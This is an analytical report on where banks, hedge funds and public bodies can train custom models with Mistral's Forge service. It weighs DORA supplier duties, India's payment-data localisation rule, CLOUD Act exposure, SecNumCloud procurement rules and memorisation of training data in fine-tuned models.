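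| Test | EVE | Mistral Small 3.2, its base model | Qwen3, with 30 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, several right answers | 77.7 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, one right answer | 96.4 | 83.5 | 93.0 |
| Open questions without documents | 96.4 | 91.8 | 94.9 |
| Open questions with documents | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.8 |

Training improved Mistral's model on every test, including the one where it was given documents, so retrieval didn't make the training redundant. But on that test the free model Qwen3, which had no special training in Earth science, scored higher than EVE, so switching to Qwen3 would have raised the score more than the training did.

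The result isn't decisive. Other language models marked the open answers, and in side-by-side comparisons with Qwen3's they chose EVE's 52% of the time. The developers also supplied the relevant documents, whereas a real system has to find them and sometimes fails. And EVE was clearly better at the multiple-choice questions, which the models answered from their own knowledge.

The finished EVE system combines both methods, searching about 365,000 documents and giving the relevant ones to the trained model. Mistral also sells both. It says it launched a toolkit for building search systems in May 2026 and a retrieval product for complex documents in August. For legal research and case handling, Mistral's *Sovereign AI for public institutions* promises "source-grounded outputs", meaning answers tied to particular documents. Such answers normally require retrieval, even if the customer has also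 trained the model.

Salamanca gave another reason to own a model. Some companies had built products on closed models, and their systems crashed when an update made one model wordier. BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI as it takes on OpenAI* lists protection from model changes and withdrawals among Forge's possible benefits. An open model on the customer's own machines gives the same protection without any training, because nobody else can update it.

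Custom training is easier to justify when a general model can't make sense of the material, as with Ericsson's internal programming language or a damaged papyrus. Most of a bank's documents are in ordinary English, French or German, with some specialist vocabulary. Before paying for Forge, a bank could put an open model and a searchable copy of its documents on its own servers and test them on a few hundred real questions. If the search finds the right documents but the model misreads them, training may help. If the search finds the wrong documents, the bank should fix that first.

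## What financial rules require of each training location

For financial firms in the EU, the main law on outside technology suppliers is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It regulates how a bank chooses, monitors and leaves its suppliers, and most of those duties remain when the bank trains on its own machines. It doesn't require the bank to keep training data on its own premises, or even in the EU, although the case for Forge began with the premise that local law limits where a bank's data may go or who may handle it.

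### Location and contracts under DORA

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as DORA, applies to banks, insurers, investment firms and most fund managers, among others. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that it "does not impose a data localisation obligation".

Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but the articles are consistent with this one. Every contract for an information and communication technology (ICT) service must name the regions or countries where the supplier will store and process data, and the supplier must give advance notice if it plans to change them. Before letting a supplier subcontract an important service, a bank must weigh the risks, particularly if the subcontractor is outside the EU. These rules would have little purpose if the data had to stay in the bank's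 own building.

The contract only has to name a region or country, so a bank could still comply if it commits to Mistral's future capacity before Mistral has chosen the sites. For example, the contract could limit the sites to France and Sweden.

Some duties apply to every ICT contract. Before signing, the bank must assess the risks and check that the supplier meets appropriate security standards. It must also enter the contract in a register that its supervisor can ask to see. The contract must protect the confidentiality of the data, require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's supervisors, and let the bank recover its data in an accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier becomes insolvent. Mistral is less than four years old, so a bank should take the insolvency clause seriously and make sure it states whether checkpoints and weights count as the bank's data.

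Stricter duties apply when the service supports a "critical or important function". This is a function whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services, or whose failure would materially impair its compliance with its licence or with financial law. For such functions:

- the contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier;
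- the bank must have a tested exit plan, and the supplier must keep the service going during a transition period;
- the bank must tell its supervisor about the contract while it is still planning it.

This test depends on the effect of a failure and has little to do with how secret the data is. A bank could send a supplier its most sensitive client files to train a minor internal tool without triggering the stricter duties. The ordinary confidentiality clause and data protection law would still apply.

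### Does software on the bank's own machines count?

Training on-premises may not exempt a bank from these supplier duties, which apply only to ICT services. DORA defines ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems", supplied "on an ongoing basis". A licence for software that the bank runs itself doesn't obviously fit, because the bank owns the computers and the supplier may do nothing after delivery. But the definition expressly includes hardware services with technical support through software or firmware updates, and a recital lists software providers among the suppliers that the law should cover.

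Someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) this exact question in April 2024. The EBA rejected it that July because the answer to another question was already forthcoming. The European Commission wrote that answer, and EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published it as *DORA030*. The Commission said that the definition is intentionally broad and that firms must assess for themselves which of their services it covers, but didn't mention on-premises licences.

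The rules for the supplier register removed most of the doubt. In December 2024 the European Union published a list of 19 types of ICT service for firms to use in their registers. One is software licensing, described as "Provision of software run on premises". The law firm CMS takes this to include even a simple licence without support, an interpretation it calls "surprisingly broad" (*EU's final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services*).

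A bank could argue that a list for filling in a register can't widen DORA's definition, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle that definitively. The argument is somewhat persuasive for software that a bank buys once and never updates, but weak for Forge, which involves a platform licence and normally some continuing support. The list also has separate types for maintenance and consulting, and the consulting type would probably cover Mistral's forward-deployed scientists. A bank that uses Forge on-premises should therefore treat Mistral as an ICT supplier.

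Training on-premises may even make the register longer. A manufacturer that supports its hardware with firmware updates is an ICT supplier under DORA, so the bank may have to add the maker of its servers. It may also have to add the vendor of the software that shares GPUs among jobs. On Mistral Compute, those companies would be Mistral's suppliers, and the bank would list them only if a critical service depended on them.

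A bank that downloads an open model and trains it without Forge probably has the fewest entries because no one provides it with a continuing service for the model, but it also has no supplier to call when a training run fails.

### What the European Central Bank adds for cloud services

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has published a guide to how it expects them to apply DORA to cloud services (ECB, 2025). The guide isn't legally binding, but ECB staff inspect these banks, so a bank that departs from it should expect to explain why.

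The guide covers Mistral Compute because it is a cloud service, and Mistral controls the underlying hardware even on a bare-metal server. The guide probably also covers a Forge job on Mistral's own clusters, because the bank would be using a provider's pool of computers over a network. It doesn't cover self-hosted training in a data centre that the bank runs itself, but it does cover training on a private network inside a cloud provider's data centre, which Mistral also calls "self-hosted".

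The ECB considers it good practice for banks to restrict the countries where a cloud provider can store their data, and to monitor whether the provider complies. It advises banks to list acceptable countries for each kind of data, taking account of political risks and the reach of foreign laws. The list should cover all the data in the arrangement, including non-personal data. Most EU banks would probably accept Mistral Compute's European sites.

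The ECB also suggests that a bank may want the right to end the contract if the provider moves the data to a data centre in another country. Mistral is expanding into Sweden, so a bank whose contract names only France could use such a right if Mistral wanted to move its training job there. A contract that names the whole EU would give the bank less control over such a move.

Under binding rules that supplement DORA, a bank must encrypt data in storage, in transit and, where feasible, in use. Mistral doesn't list encryption in use for Mistral Compute, so a bank would have to ask for it or record why it isn't feasible. The same rules apply to the bank's own machines, so training in-house doesn't remove the requirement, but it does change who could read the data in memory.

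The ECB points out that a cloud provider has the technical ability to cut off any customer at any time. A bank can limit the damage a cutoff would do to a training project by regularly copying checkpoints to its own storage. This fits the ECB's recommendation to consider keeping backups physically and logically separate from the original system.

### Example: a model trained on customer complaints

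Suppose a large Italian bank wants to train a model to sort new customer complaints and draft answers, using several years of past complaints and staff replies.

The bank first has to decide whether the model will support a critical or important function. If employees check every draft and could easily go back to writing replies themselves, a failure would slow them down but probably wouldn't threaten the bank's compliance. If the model answers most complaints alone and the bank keeps only a few employees to help, a long failure could cause the bank to breach its legal obligations to customers. The same model, trained on the same files, could therefore come under either set of duties, depending on how the bank uses it.

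The bank may also need to assess training and use separately, since a week-long interruption to training delays the new model by a week, while losing the finished model for a week leads to a growing number of complaints. The bank could reasonably treat a contract for training alone as non-critical, provided it can run the finished model without that contract. Training and use are harder to separate if the right to use the weights depends on the Forge licence.

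In this table, an asterisk marks duties that apply only to critical or important functions.

| Duty | Mistral's own clusters | Mistral Compute | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the service in the register | Yes | Yes | Yes, including support and embedded scientists |
| Assess risks before signing | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly those from the software and Mistral's access |
| Name the countries in the contract | Yes, and the bank has to ask Mistral for a location | Yes, and Mistral already offers Europe | Yes, mainly for remote support |
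| Secure the return of data | Corpus, checkpoints and weights | Corpus, checkpoints and weights | Only copies that Mistral or its staff hold |
| Secure audit rights* | Over Mistral's sites, systems and staff | Over Mistral's sites, systems and staff | Over Mistral's software development and support |
| Assess subcontractors* | Yes, including any building operator | Yes, including any building operator | Only those behind the software and support |
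| Prepare an exit plan* | For moving the data, weights and training | For moving the data, weights and training | For replacing the software, and perhaps the model |
| Follow the ECB's cloud guide | Probably | Yes | No, if the bank runs the data centre |
| Protect and back up the systems | Mistral does most of the work, but the bank stays responsible | Shared work, but the bank stays responsible | The bank does nearly all the work |

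If a bank trains a model on its own premises, the ECB's expectations for cloud services don't apply, and the bank has much less to negotiate about location and the return of data. But if a Mistral engineer in Singapore reads error logs from the bank's cluster, the contract still has to name Singapore.

Listing subcontractors also becomes simpler. For a critical function, the bank's register must include every subcontractor whose failure would impair the security or continuity of the service. The European Union's list of ICT services includes facilities and physical security, so the bank might have to register the company that operates the building. For Mistral's French sites, the bank would have to get that company's name from Mistral to complete the register.

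A bank has audit rights in all three training locations, but they cover different things. If a critical function runs on Mistral's machines, the bank can't accept the standard limit of one audit a year with 90 days' notice, because DORA doesn't allow other contract terms to restrict the bank's access. If training is on-premises, the bank no longer needs to inspect Mistral's data centre, but it still needs to examine how Mistral builds and distributes its software, which matters given the tampered packages of May 2026.

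A security certificate doesn't count as an audit in the register. The bank must give the date its own staff, a group of customers or an auditor it appointed last examined the service. If none of them has, the bank must enter 31 December 9999.

Starting from an open model such as Mistral Small 4 would help the bank's exit plan more than changing the training location. If the bank trains on-premises from a closed Mistral model, it holds the weights but may lose the right to use them when the licence ends. Its plan then has to include a replacement model, or a contract that lets it keep running the old one during a transition.

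If employees check every draft, the main regulatory difference between Mistral Compute and on-premises training is a few contract clauses and the ECB's guide. Meeting those requirements takes time from lawyers and risk managers, but four training servers could cost $1.2 million, so DORA alone would rarely justify buying them.

Weak bargaining power is a better reason to train in-house. The clauses are mandatory, so a bank couldn't lawfully sign if Mistral refused to give advance notice when an existing supplier moved data to another country. Large banks can probably negotiate such a clause. A small savings bank might have to accept standard terms, and training on-premises would leave it with fewer terms to negotiate. But small banks are also the least likely to own enough GPUs.

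### A true localisation rule: Indian payment data

In April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued a directive giving payment system providers six months to ensure that they stored all their payment data only in India, according to its *Storage of Payment System Data*. The directive also applies to banks, because they operate or take part in payment systems, as RBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain.

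Eastern Mirror's *Data related to payments to be stored only in India* reports that companies may still process payment transactions abroad. But they must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing the payment, whichever is earlier, as Hetavkar reported in Business Standard. Companies also need the RBI's approval before sharing the data with a foreign regulator.

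An Indian bank that wanted to train a fraud detection model on a year of payment records couldn't keep those records at Mistral's sites in France for a week-long run. The exception is for processing payments, so it may not cover training. Even if it did, the bank would miss the 24-hour deadline.

Under this rule, the bank could train in its own data centre in Mumbai or on GPUs rented from a provider there, as long as the data stayed in India. Training in its own data centre in London would break the rule. Even a strict localisation law can therefore let a bank use another company's computers, and on-premises training satisfies such a law only if the premises are in the required country.

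The Indian rule and DORA both address supervisors' access. According to AZB & Partners' *RBI Clarification on the circular on storage of payment system data* (2019), the RBI wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data. India secures this by keeping the data in the country. The EU relies on contracts that require suppliers to cooperate with supervisors and, for critical functions, to let them inspect the supplier. A bank that operates in both places must satisfy both rules, so it may need to keep its Indian payment records out of a training corpus assembled in Europe.

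### The hedge fund's reason was secrecy

The motive for the best-known financial use of Forge was to protect intellectual property rather than to comply with regulation. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral had worked with financial firms on models for proprietary quantitative languages, presumably in-house programming languages for financial calculations and trading strategies. VentureBeat describes the languages as intellectual property that such firms keep on-premises and never expose to cloud AI services.

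One of these firms was the hedge fund with the custom benchmarks. Mistral trained the fund's model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. Salamanca said the result was "a unique model" that gave the fund the competitive edge it needed. She didn't name the fund or give any scores. VentureBeat's description suggests that the training ran on-premises but doesn't state this.

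If the fund's manager is in the EU and isn't small enough to be exempt, DORA applies to it, and the manager may have to list Forge in its register. But DORA wouldn't have required the manager to keep the language in its own building. A competitor who obtained the language and the code written in it might be able to copy the fund's strategies. An audit right or a promise to store data in France would do little to help after that, and the fund would struggle to prove how much money it had lost.

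The fund also had more reason to train a custom model than the bank with the complaints, because a general model with access to past complaints and current policies might draft good replies in Italian.

Mistral's scientists helped write the benchmarks, so keeping information from cloud providers didn't keep it from Mistral. A firm that also wants secrecy should decide which parts of its code those scientists need to see, and could give them invented strategies written in the language it actually uses.

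### Which banks and insurers use Forge?

No bank or insurer has publicly confirmed training a model with Forge. None of the partners VentureBeat named at the launch was a financial firm. Mistral advertises work with Belfius, HSBC and BNP Paribas, but doesn't link their results to Forge. The evidence for financial customers is therefore mainly Salamanca's account of unnamed firms, and she described only the hedge fund in any detail.

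An EU bank that licenses Forge must record it in its supplier register, wherever it trains its models, and show the register to its supervisor on request. It must also report, at least once a year, the number of its new ICT contracts and the categories of suppliers and services involved. DORA doesn't require banks to publish their registers, so a supervisor may know that a bank uses Forge even if there is no public record of it.

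## Public bodies and access by foreign governments

DORA mostly concerns a bank's dealings with its suppliers and supervisor. Many public bodies worry more about foreign governments gaining access to their data. Where the data is stored doesn't alone determine which governments can demand it, because a court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to hand over data from servers abroad.

The standard example is a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, where an inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives, Anton Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde, both named in the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025). Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, conceded under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data in EU data centres would be kept from the US government, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government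 access*. The key line in ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* is "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux was describing Microsoft's legal position, and his statement doesn't establish whether the company has ever handed over French data.

Other countries claim the same power. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires more than 60 states to have the power to order companies on their territory to produce data the companies control. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists France, Belgium, Spain and the UK among the countries that apply this power to data stored abroad. If a Belgian ministry trained a model on Mistral's machines in Essonne, French courts could therefore order Mistral to produce the files the ministry had put there.

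### The test in the CLOUD Act

The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 to settle a dispute over emails stored on a Microsoft server in Ireland. An appeals court had ruled in 2016 that the Stored Communications Act, the main American law on access to stored messages and files, didn't reach data abroad. Under the amended law, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2713* shows the same wording in April 2026.

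An order can succeed only under three conditions. The company must provide communications services, or offer storage or processing to the public over a network. Cloud companies do this, but a ministry that runs a cluster for its own staff doesn't. An American court must also have jurisdiction over the company, and the company must possess or control the data.

American jurisdiction over European companies is easier to establish than many of them might expect. In *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, a legal memo for the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022) explain that the act covers American companies, foreign companies with an American office, and foreign companies with enough other contacts in the country. They cite a civil case against a German software firm that had no American office, took payment only in euros and wrote its contracts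 under German law. The firm had 156 American customers over about three years, worth just under $200,000. In 2018 an appeals court called it a close decision but allowed the case to go ahead.

That kind of jurisdiction covers only disputes related to the company's American business. But a company whose US presence is so extensive that it is "essentially at home" there can face orders on any subject.

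The CLOUD Act doesn't define control. In *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) found that American courts applying the phrase in other laws consider both legal control (the right to obtain the data) and day-to-day control (the practical ability to get at it). Complete control of either kind would probably be enough. A contract that gives the customer all rights in its data may therefore not help much if the provider's administrators can open the files.

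### Contesting an order

American investigators need a warrant to get the contents of stored files. A judge must find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a specific crime, and the warrant must describe what investigators are looking for. The Justice Department says this rules out bulk collection. An investigator could get a suspect's records from a training corpus with a warrant, but would struggle to justify taking the whole corpus.

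The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order on two main grounds. One, set out in the CLOUD Act itself, applies if the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and if disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. In July 2022, when Ramos and colleagues wrote their memo, only the UK and Australia had signed such agreements.

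Providers can otherwise rely on comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. The judge weighs the two countries' interests and can rule against the foreign one. In the 1980s, American prosecutors investigating drug trafficking served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank argued that foreign law prevented it from releasing them. Hemmings and colleagues describe how the courts weighed the two interests and ruled for the prosecutors.

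A European provider could argue that Article 48 of the GDPR recognises foreign orders for personal data only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The provider could then show the judge a real conflict of laws, but Article 48 doesn't bind the American court. In one case a court fined a foreign company $50,000 for each day it ignored a subpoena, although such fines are hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

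An order for cloud data usually goes to the provider rather than the customer, and the provider decides whether to fight it. However, Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* notes that American prosecutors have guidance to approach an enterprise customer before its cloud provider. A ministry with its own data centre doesn't need to rely on that guidance, because investigators have no cloud provider to approach.

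FISA, another American law, governs surveillance for foreign intelligence and doesn't require evidence of a crime. For a defence or foreign ministry, it is probably a greater concern than the CLOUD Act.

### Mistral's American ties

Ramos and colleagues treat a parent company as controlling its subsidiary's data, and Microsoft France has an American parent. Mistral is a French company with no American parent, so it is less exposed than Microsoft to access by the US government, but it has several other connections to the United States.

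Mistral's most important link to the United States is its sales there. Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that Mistral earns about 75% of its revenue in Europe and exports to the United States and Asia. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) also records his year-end revenue target of €1 billion. Even a few per cent of that would far exceed the German firm's $200,000. Mistral also offers inference in the United States and has an office in Palo Alto. An American court would very likely accept jurisdiction over Mistral in a case about its American business.

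A French ministry's training data has no obvious link to that business, which would give Mistral a reasonable argument against an order. The argument would be weaker if staff in California could log in to the French clusters. If a separate American subsidiary employs them, a court could order the subsidiary to produce any data it can access. Mistral doesn't publish which of its offices have such access, so a public buyer should ask and write the answer into the contract.

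Mistral's American investors matter less for access to data. They include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, as well as Nvidia and Microsoft. A minority shareholder normally has no right to open a customer's files, and a court can't make it hand over files it can't obtain.

American investigators can reach customer data more directly through Mistral's suppliers. If Google Cloud, one of Mistral's sub-processors, holds some of that data, they can serve an order on Google without involving Mistral. Mistral also distributes its models through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds, according to Raconteur's *Mistral bets big on European sovereign AI*. A ministry that uses a Mistral model through one of these clouds relies on an American host, even though the model's developer is French.

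Mistral also has foreign ties outside the United States. It has a very small stake in Campus IA, a planned data-centre site at Fouju, southeast of Paris, whose backers include the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Mensch expects part of the site to supply Mistral with data-centre space, but a landlord wouldn't ordinarily have access to a tenant's data.

### Applying the test to each training place

| Where the training runs | Who could receive an American order | How likely it is to reach the data |
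|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own clusters | Mistral or an American sub-processor | Possible, because Mistral runs the machines |
| Mistral Compute, managed | Mistral or an American sub-processor | Possible, because Mistral's staff need administrator accounts |
| Mistral Compute, bare metal | Mistral | Less likely if only the customer can log in |
| A private network in an American company's cloud | The cloud company | Likely if the company can read the data |
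| On-premises | The customer, or a supplier that has a copy | Unlikely for a public body, unless a supplier has access |

Encryption helps in some of these cases. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt data, and Ramos and colleagues think it would be hard to show that a provider controls files it has no key to. A Mistral Compute customer that keeps its own keys therefore has good protection for a stored corpus, but less while a training job is running.

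With on-premises training, Mistral doesn't hold the data, provided its staff take no copies and have no remote access. If staff do have copies or remote access, their nationality could matter. American courts can subpoena US citizens abroad and fine them up to $100,000 for refusing. In theory, prosecutors can't use an employee to get around their lack of jurisdiction over the employer. Ramos and colleagues think prosecutors most likely can in practice, since an employee might hand over the files without telling anyone. They advise against employing Americans who have access to relevant data. Limiting everyone's access would be a less discriminatory way to reduce the same risk.

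Using its own data centre protects a bank less than it protects a ministry. If a French bank has a New York branch, American prosecutors can subpoena the branch for records held in Paris. They used the same approach with the Bank of Nova Scotia. Neither Mistral's location nor the bank's choice of where to train affects that order.

### Nvidia chips are a supply risk

Critics of European "sovereign" AI often point out that it runs on American chips, as Mistral's does. PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership* describes Mistral and Nvidia's June 2025 agreement to build AI cloud infrastructure in France. Asked whether Europe could compete without depending on outside suppliers, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that it obviously couldn't.

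Selling a chip doesn't give Nvidia a copy of the data it processes, so an American court can't get a ministry's data by ordering Nvidia to produce it. The danger is that the US government could restrict exports, or that Nvidia could stop providing replacements and software updates. Chips already installed would keep working for some time, but repairs and expansion would become harder.

On-premises training doesn't remove this risk, and HTX's own cluster also uses Nvidia GPUs. A single agency may be worse off than Mistral, which orders chips by the thousand and can move work between sites. To reduce the risk, the agency can buy spare machines and keep its model weights in a format that other hardware can run, though these measures are unrelated to the CLOUD Act.

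### The Cloudera partnership

In September 2026, Mistral agreed to integrate its models with the data platform of Cloudera, an American company. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudera brings Mistral AI’s frontier models into its secure hybrid data environments* (2026) valued the deal at nine figures. The deal appeals to Mistral because large organisations already keep 30 exabytes of data on Cloudera's platform. The partners also plan to train custom models on that data, and Cloudera (2026) says customers will be able to run these models in several environments, including "sovereign" ones.

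LeMagIT's *Mistral AI et Cloudera s'allient autour de l'IA privée* (2026) cautions that the talk of sovereignty needs qualifying. The French trade publication sees the alliance mainly as "private AI", meaning control over infrastructure and data for banks, manufacturers and public bodies. Two months later, LeMagIT published *Cloudera promet enfin une offre véritablement souveraine* (2026), about a new product, Cloudera for Digital Sovereignty. The word "enfin" (at last) in the headline implies that Cloudera's earlier products were not truly sovereign.

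The disagreement is partly about definitions. Mistral defines sovereign AI as AI that keeps data, intelligence, computing and operations under the customer's control. The definition doesn't include the supplier's nationality. If a ministry installs Cloudera's software in its own data centre and blocks remote access, Cloudera has no data to hand over. If the ministry uses a cloud service that Cloudera manages, Cloudera, an American company, may control the files. Both arrangements can fairly be called private, but only the first offers much protection from an order by American authorities.

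### What French public buyers must satisfy

France has purchasing rules that address this concern. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its technical, organisational and legal requirements. According to *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?* by LSTI, one of the bodies that assess applicants, it is the strictest French standard for cloud providers and is meant for the most sensitive data of public and private organisations.

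The current rules, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), address foreign law directly. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and non-EU companies together may not hold more than 39%. Any supplier the provider uses that is controlled by a non-EU company must not be able to obtain customers' data. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* explains that hosting, support and administration must also stay in Europe.

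Under these rules, the combined stake of Mistral's American shareholders could affect whether Mistral qualifies, although it doesn't give investigators access to data. ASML's 11% wouldn't count towards either limit because ASML is Dutch. Mistral's funding announcements don't give enough detail to work out the total for the others.

A service that uses American technology can still obtain SecNumCloud qualification. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software and qualified on 17 December 2025. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that S3NS controls operations and access, and can inspect Google's source code. The French state therefore accepts that a European operator can run American software without giving the American company access to the data.

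Mistral hasn't announced that Mistral Compute holds the SecNumCloud qualification or that it has applied for it. *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle 100 % made in France* (Boero, 2026) reports that Mistral and the French cloud company Numspot announced a separate managed AI service in September 2026 and began the SecNumCloud qualification process for it. A ministry would need to ask whether that service will include Forge training or only the use of finished models.

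Mistral's software is also available on Outscale, Dassault Systèmes' cloud business, whose public cloud services already hold the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification, according to Dassault Systèmes' *OUTSCALE, the first Cloud qualified with SecNumCloud 3.2*. Mistral's enterprise assistant and its AI Studio have run there since November 2025, according to Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025). Neither product is Forge, and the cloud's qualification doesn't automatically extend to software that another company runs on it. But a ministry without GPUs could sensibly request a self-hosted Forge job on such a cloud.

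Article 31 of SREN, a French digital law of May 2024, imposes a narrower duty than the marketing suggests. It applies when the state or one of its agencies puts particularly sensitive data in a private company's cloud, and a breach could harm public order, public safety, health or intellectual property. The service must protect that data from access by non-EU authorities unless EU or national law authorises it. SecNumCloud qualification is the obvious way to show that it does so. The article concerns cloud services, so a ministry that trains a model in its own data centre doesn't need a qualified provider for that work.

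French politicians may want to go further. In July 2026, after 45 hearings, an Assemblée nationale inquiry adopted a report on digital dependence, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026). According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, it contains 18 recommendations and 29 proposals. These don't bind public buyers unless the government or parliament acts on them.

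### The European Commission's criteria

European countries define "sovereign cloud" differently. According to DLA Piper's *Algorithm To Advantage*, France and Germany expect legal protection from foreign authorities, while the UK and Italy are less strict.

The European Commission introduced its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for its own purchasing. A buyer rates each bid's sovereignty from 0 to 4 on eight objectives and can reject any bid that falls below a minimum on one of them. The buyer then combines the ratings into a weighted score, in which supply chain counts for 20% and legal protection from foreign jurisdictions for 10%.

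In *Risque pour la souveraineté française concernant le cloud européen*, a written question to the French government, the MP Bastien Lachaud relays cloud companies' concerns about how the framework treats immunity from laws such as the CLOUD Act. The weighting looks odd because a bid with no legal protection and full marks elsewhere would score 90 out of 100. But a buyer concerned about foreign orders to hand over data can set a high minimum for the legal objective, and such a bid would then fail whatever its total score. Under the same framework, Mistral Compute would probably do well on legal protection and lose points on supply chain because of its Nvidia chips.

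No EU law in force sets a general sovereignty test for public cloud purchases. The planned EU certification scheme for cloud services, EUCS, has been delayed for years, largely by disagreement over whether its top level should require immunity from foreign law. The Commission has been working on a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could create common rules for public buyers.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act requires cloud providers to take reasonable measures against foreign government access to non-personal data in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. The requirement covers Mistral Compute and adds to the GDPR's protection of personal data. A public buyer still has to find out how the provider would meet it.

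### Classified and ordinary data

SecNumCloud doesn't authorise a provider to host classified defence information, which falls under separate national security rules. These normally require an isolated system, approved staff and approved premises. A defence ministry that wants to train on classified reports would therefore have little use for Mistral's clusters or an ordinary Mistral Compute contract. It would need on-premises training, probably on an air-gapped system, and any Mistral scientist helping on site would need security clearance.

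Most government data isn't classified. A transport ministry might want to train a model on road standards, published decisions and internal manuals, which would tell a foreign government little that it couldn't find elsewhere. Tax files and medical records are also rarely classified, but a leak could harm many people. Either a qualified cloud or a well-run government data centre may be acceptable for these records, and the choice can depend on security staffing and cost.

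HTX makes a similar distinction. Its chief executive, Chan Tsan, called sovereignty a spectrum in a speech at Mistral's conference in Paris in May 2026. Giam reports that HTX still uses commercial clouds for less sensitive work, because they expand more easily and give access to a wide range of technology. For sensitive operations, HTX wants its own infrastructure, models and applications, because it believes it must keep control over law enforcement data.

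Chan also said sovereign AI is "non-negotiable" in public safety because social norms, working conditions and tolerance for risk differ between countries. That reason supports building a model that suits Singapore, but HTX could in principle train one on anyone's computers. The argument about control justifies having its own data centre. HTX also says it isn't seeking technological isolation, and its work with Mistral supports this, since Mistral, like Microsoft, is a foreign company.

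The same reasoning applies to HTX's planned sovereign cloud on Microsoft's Azure. If Microsoft's staff could read the data there, an American order might require the company to hand it over, even if it was stored in Singapore. The risk would be much smaller if HTX alone held the encryption keys and ran the system.

### The case against strict rules

Meeting strict sovereignty rules costs money. SecNumCloud has more than 360 requirements, according to Wimi (2026), a French maker of collaboration software that qualified in May. Each qualification lasts three years, and one ANSSI decision recommends that customers use dedicated workstations to manage the service. Providers will pass much of this cost on to public buyers, and small providers may decide not to apply.

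Mensch told the inquiry that regulation doesn't work as protection against American companies, and that compliance costs favour large firms, which are mostly American. Mistral employs five people on compliance, which he considers manageable for a company of 1,000 but daunting for a new one. He would rather governments directed their spending towards companies that do their research in Europe. Mistral would gain from that policy, but this doesn't weaken his point about small companies.

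The US Justice Department argues more broadly that countries harm both trade and criminal investigations when they force companies to keep data at home. It has an obvious interest in access to foreign data, although European police also need evidence from abroad.

Strict rules can also keep public bodies from using the best models. In June 2026, Le Monde Informatique described Mistral as clearly behind in building language models, and further behind since Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Mensch had told the inquiry a month earlier that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities credited to Mythos, but he gave no test results. A ministry that rules out every American service may have to accept weaker models for programming, research or cyber defence.

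How much the ministry gives up depends on how it writes the rule. A ban on foreign access to data would still let the ministry run an open foreign model on its own servers, because the developer never receives the files. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, for example, beat Phoenix on most general tests and could run behind the same air gap. A ban on foreign suppliers would exclude Qwen, S3NS's Google software and, for any government outside France, Mistral.

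## What the trained model still reveals, and the duties it brings

A ministry can keep its files out of reach of foreign courts and suppliers by training a model on its own servers, but the model's weights will still contain traces of those files. Anyone who can query the model or copy a checkpoint may be able to recover part of the text.

### How much a trained model reproduces

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages or details from its training data, as opposed to general patterns. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's output for long stretches that match the training text exactly, often 30 or 50 tokens in a row (roughly 20 to 40 words).

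Memorisation is sometimes the aim, as when HTX wanted Phoenix to learn Singapore's statutes. But the same process could lead a bank's model to reproduce a client's loan file.

A hospital study comes closest to what a Forge customer might do. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The model's first suggested diagnosis was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning. But across 10,000 responses it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. The researchers had left identifying details in the records on purpose, so a hospital that removed them first would expose fewer of them.

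The rate rose when the model was given more of a record. With short excerpts, 2.3% of responses contained 30 consecutive tokens from the record, compared with 28.2% for excerpts ten times as long. The original Llama 3, which was not trained on the records, reached 7.2% on the long excerpts, probably because hospital notes share so much standard wording.

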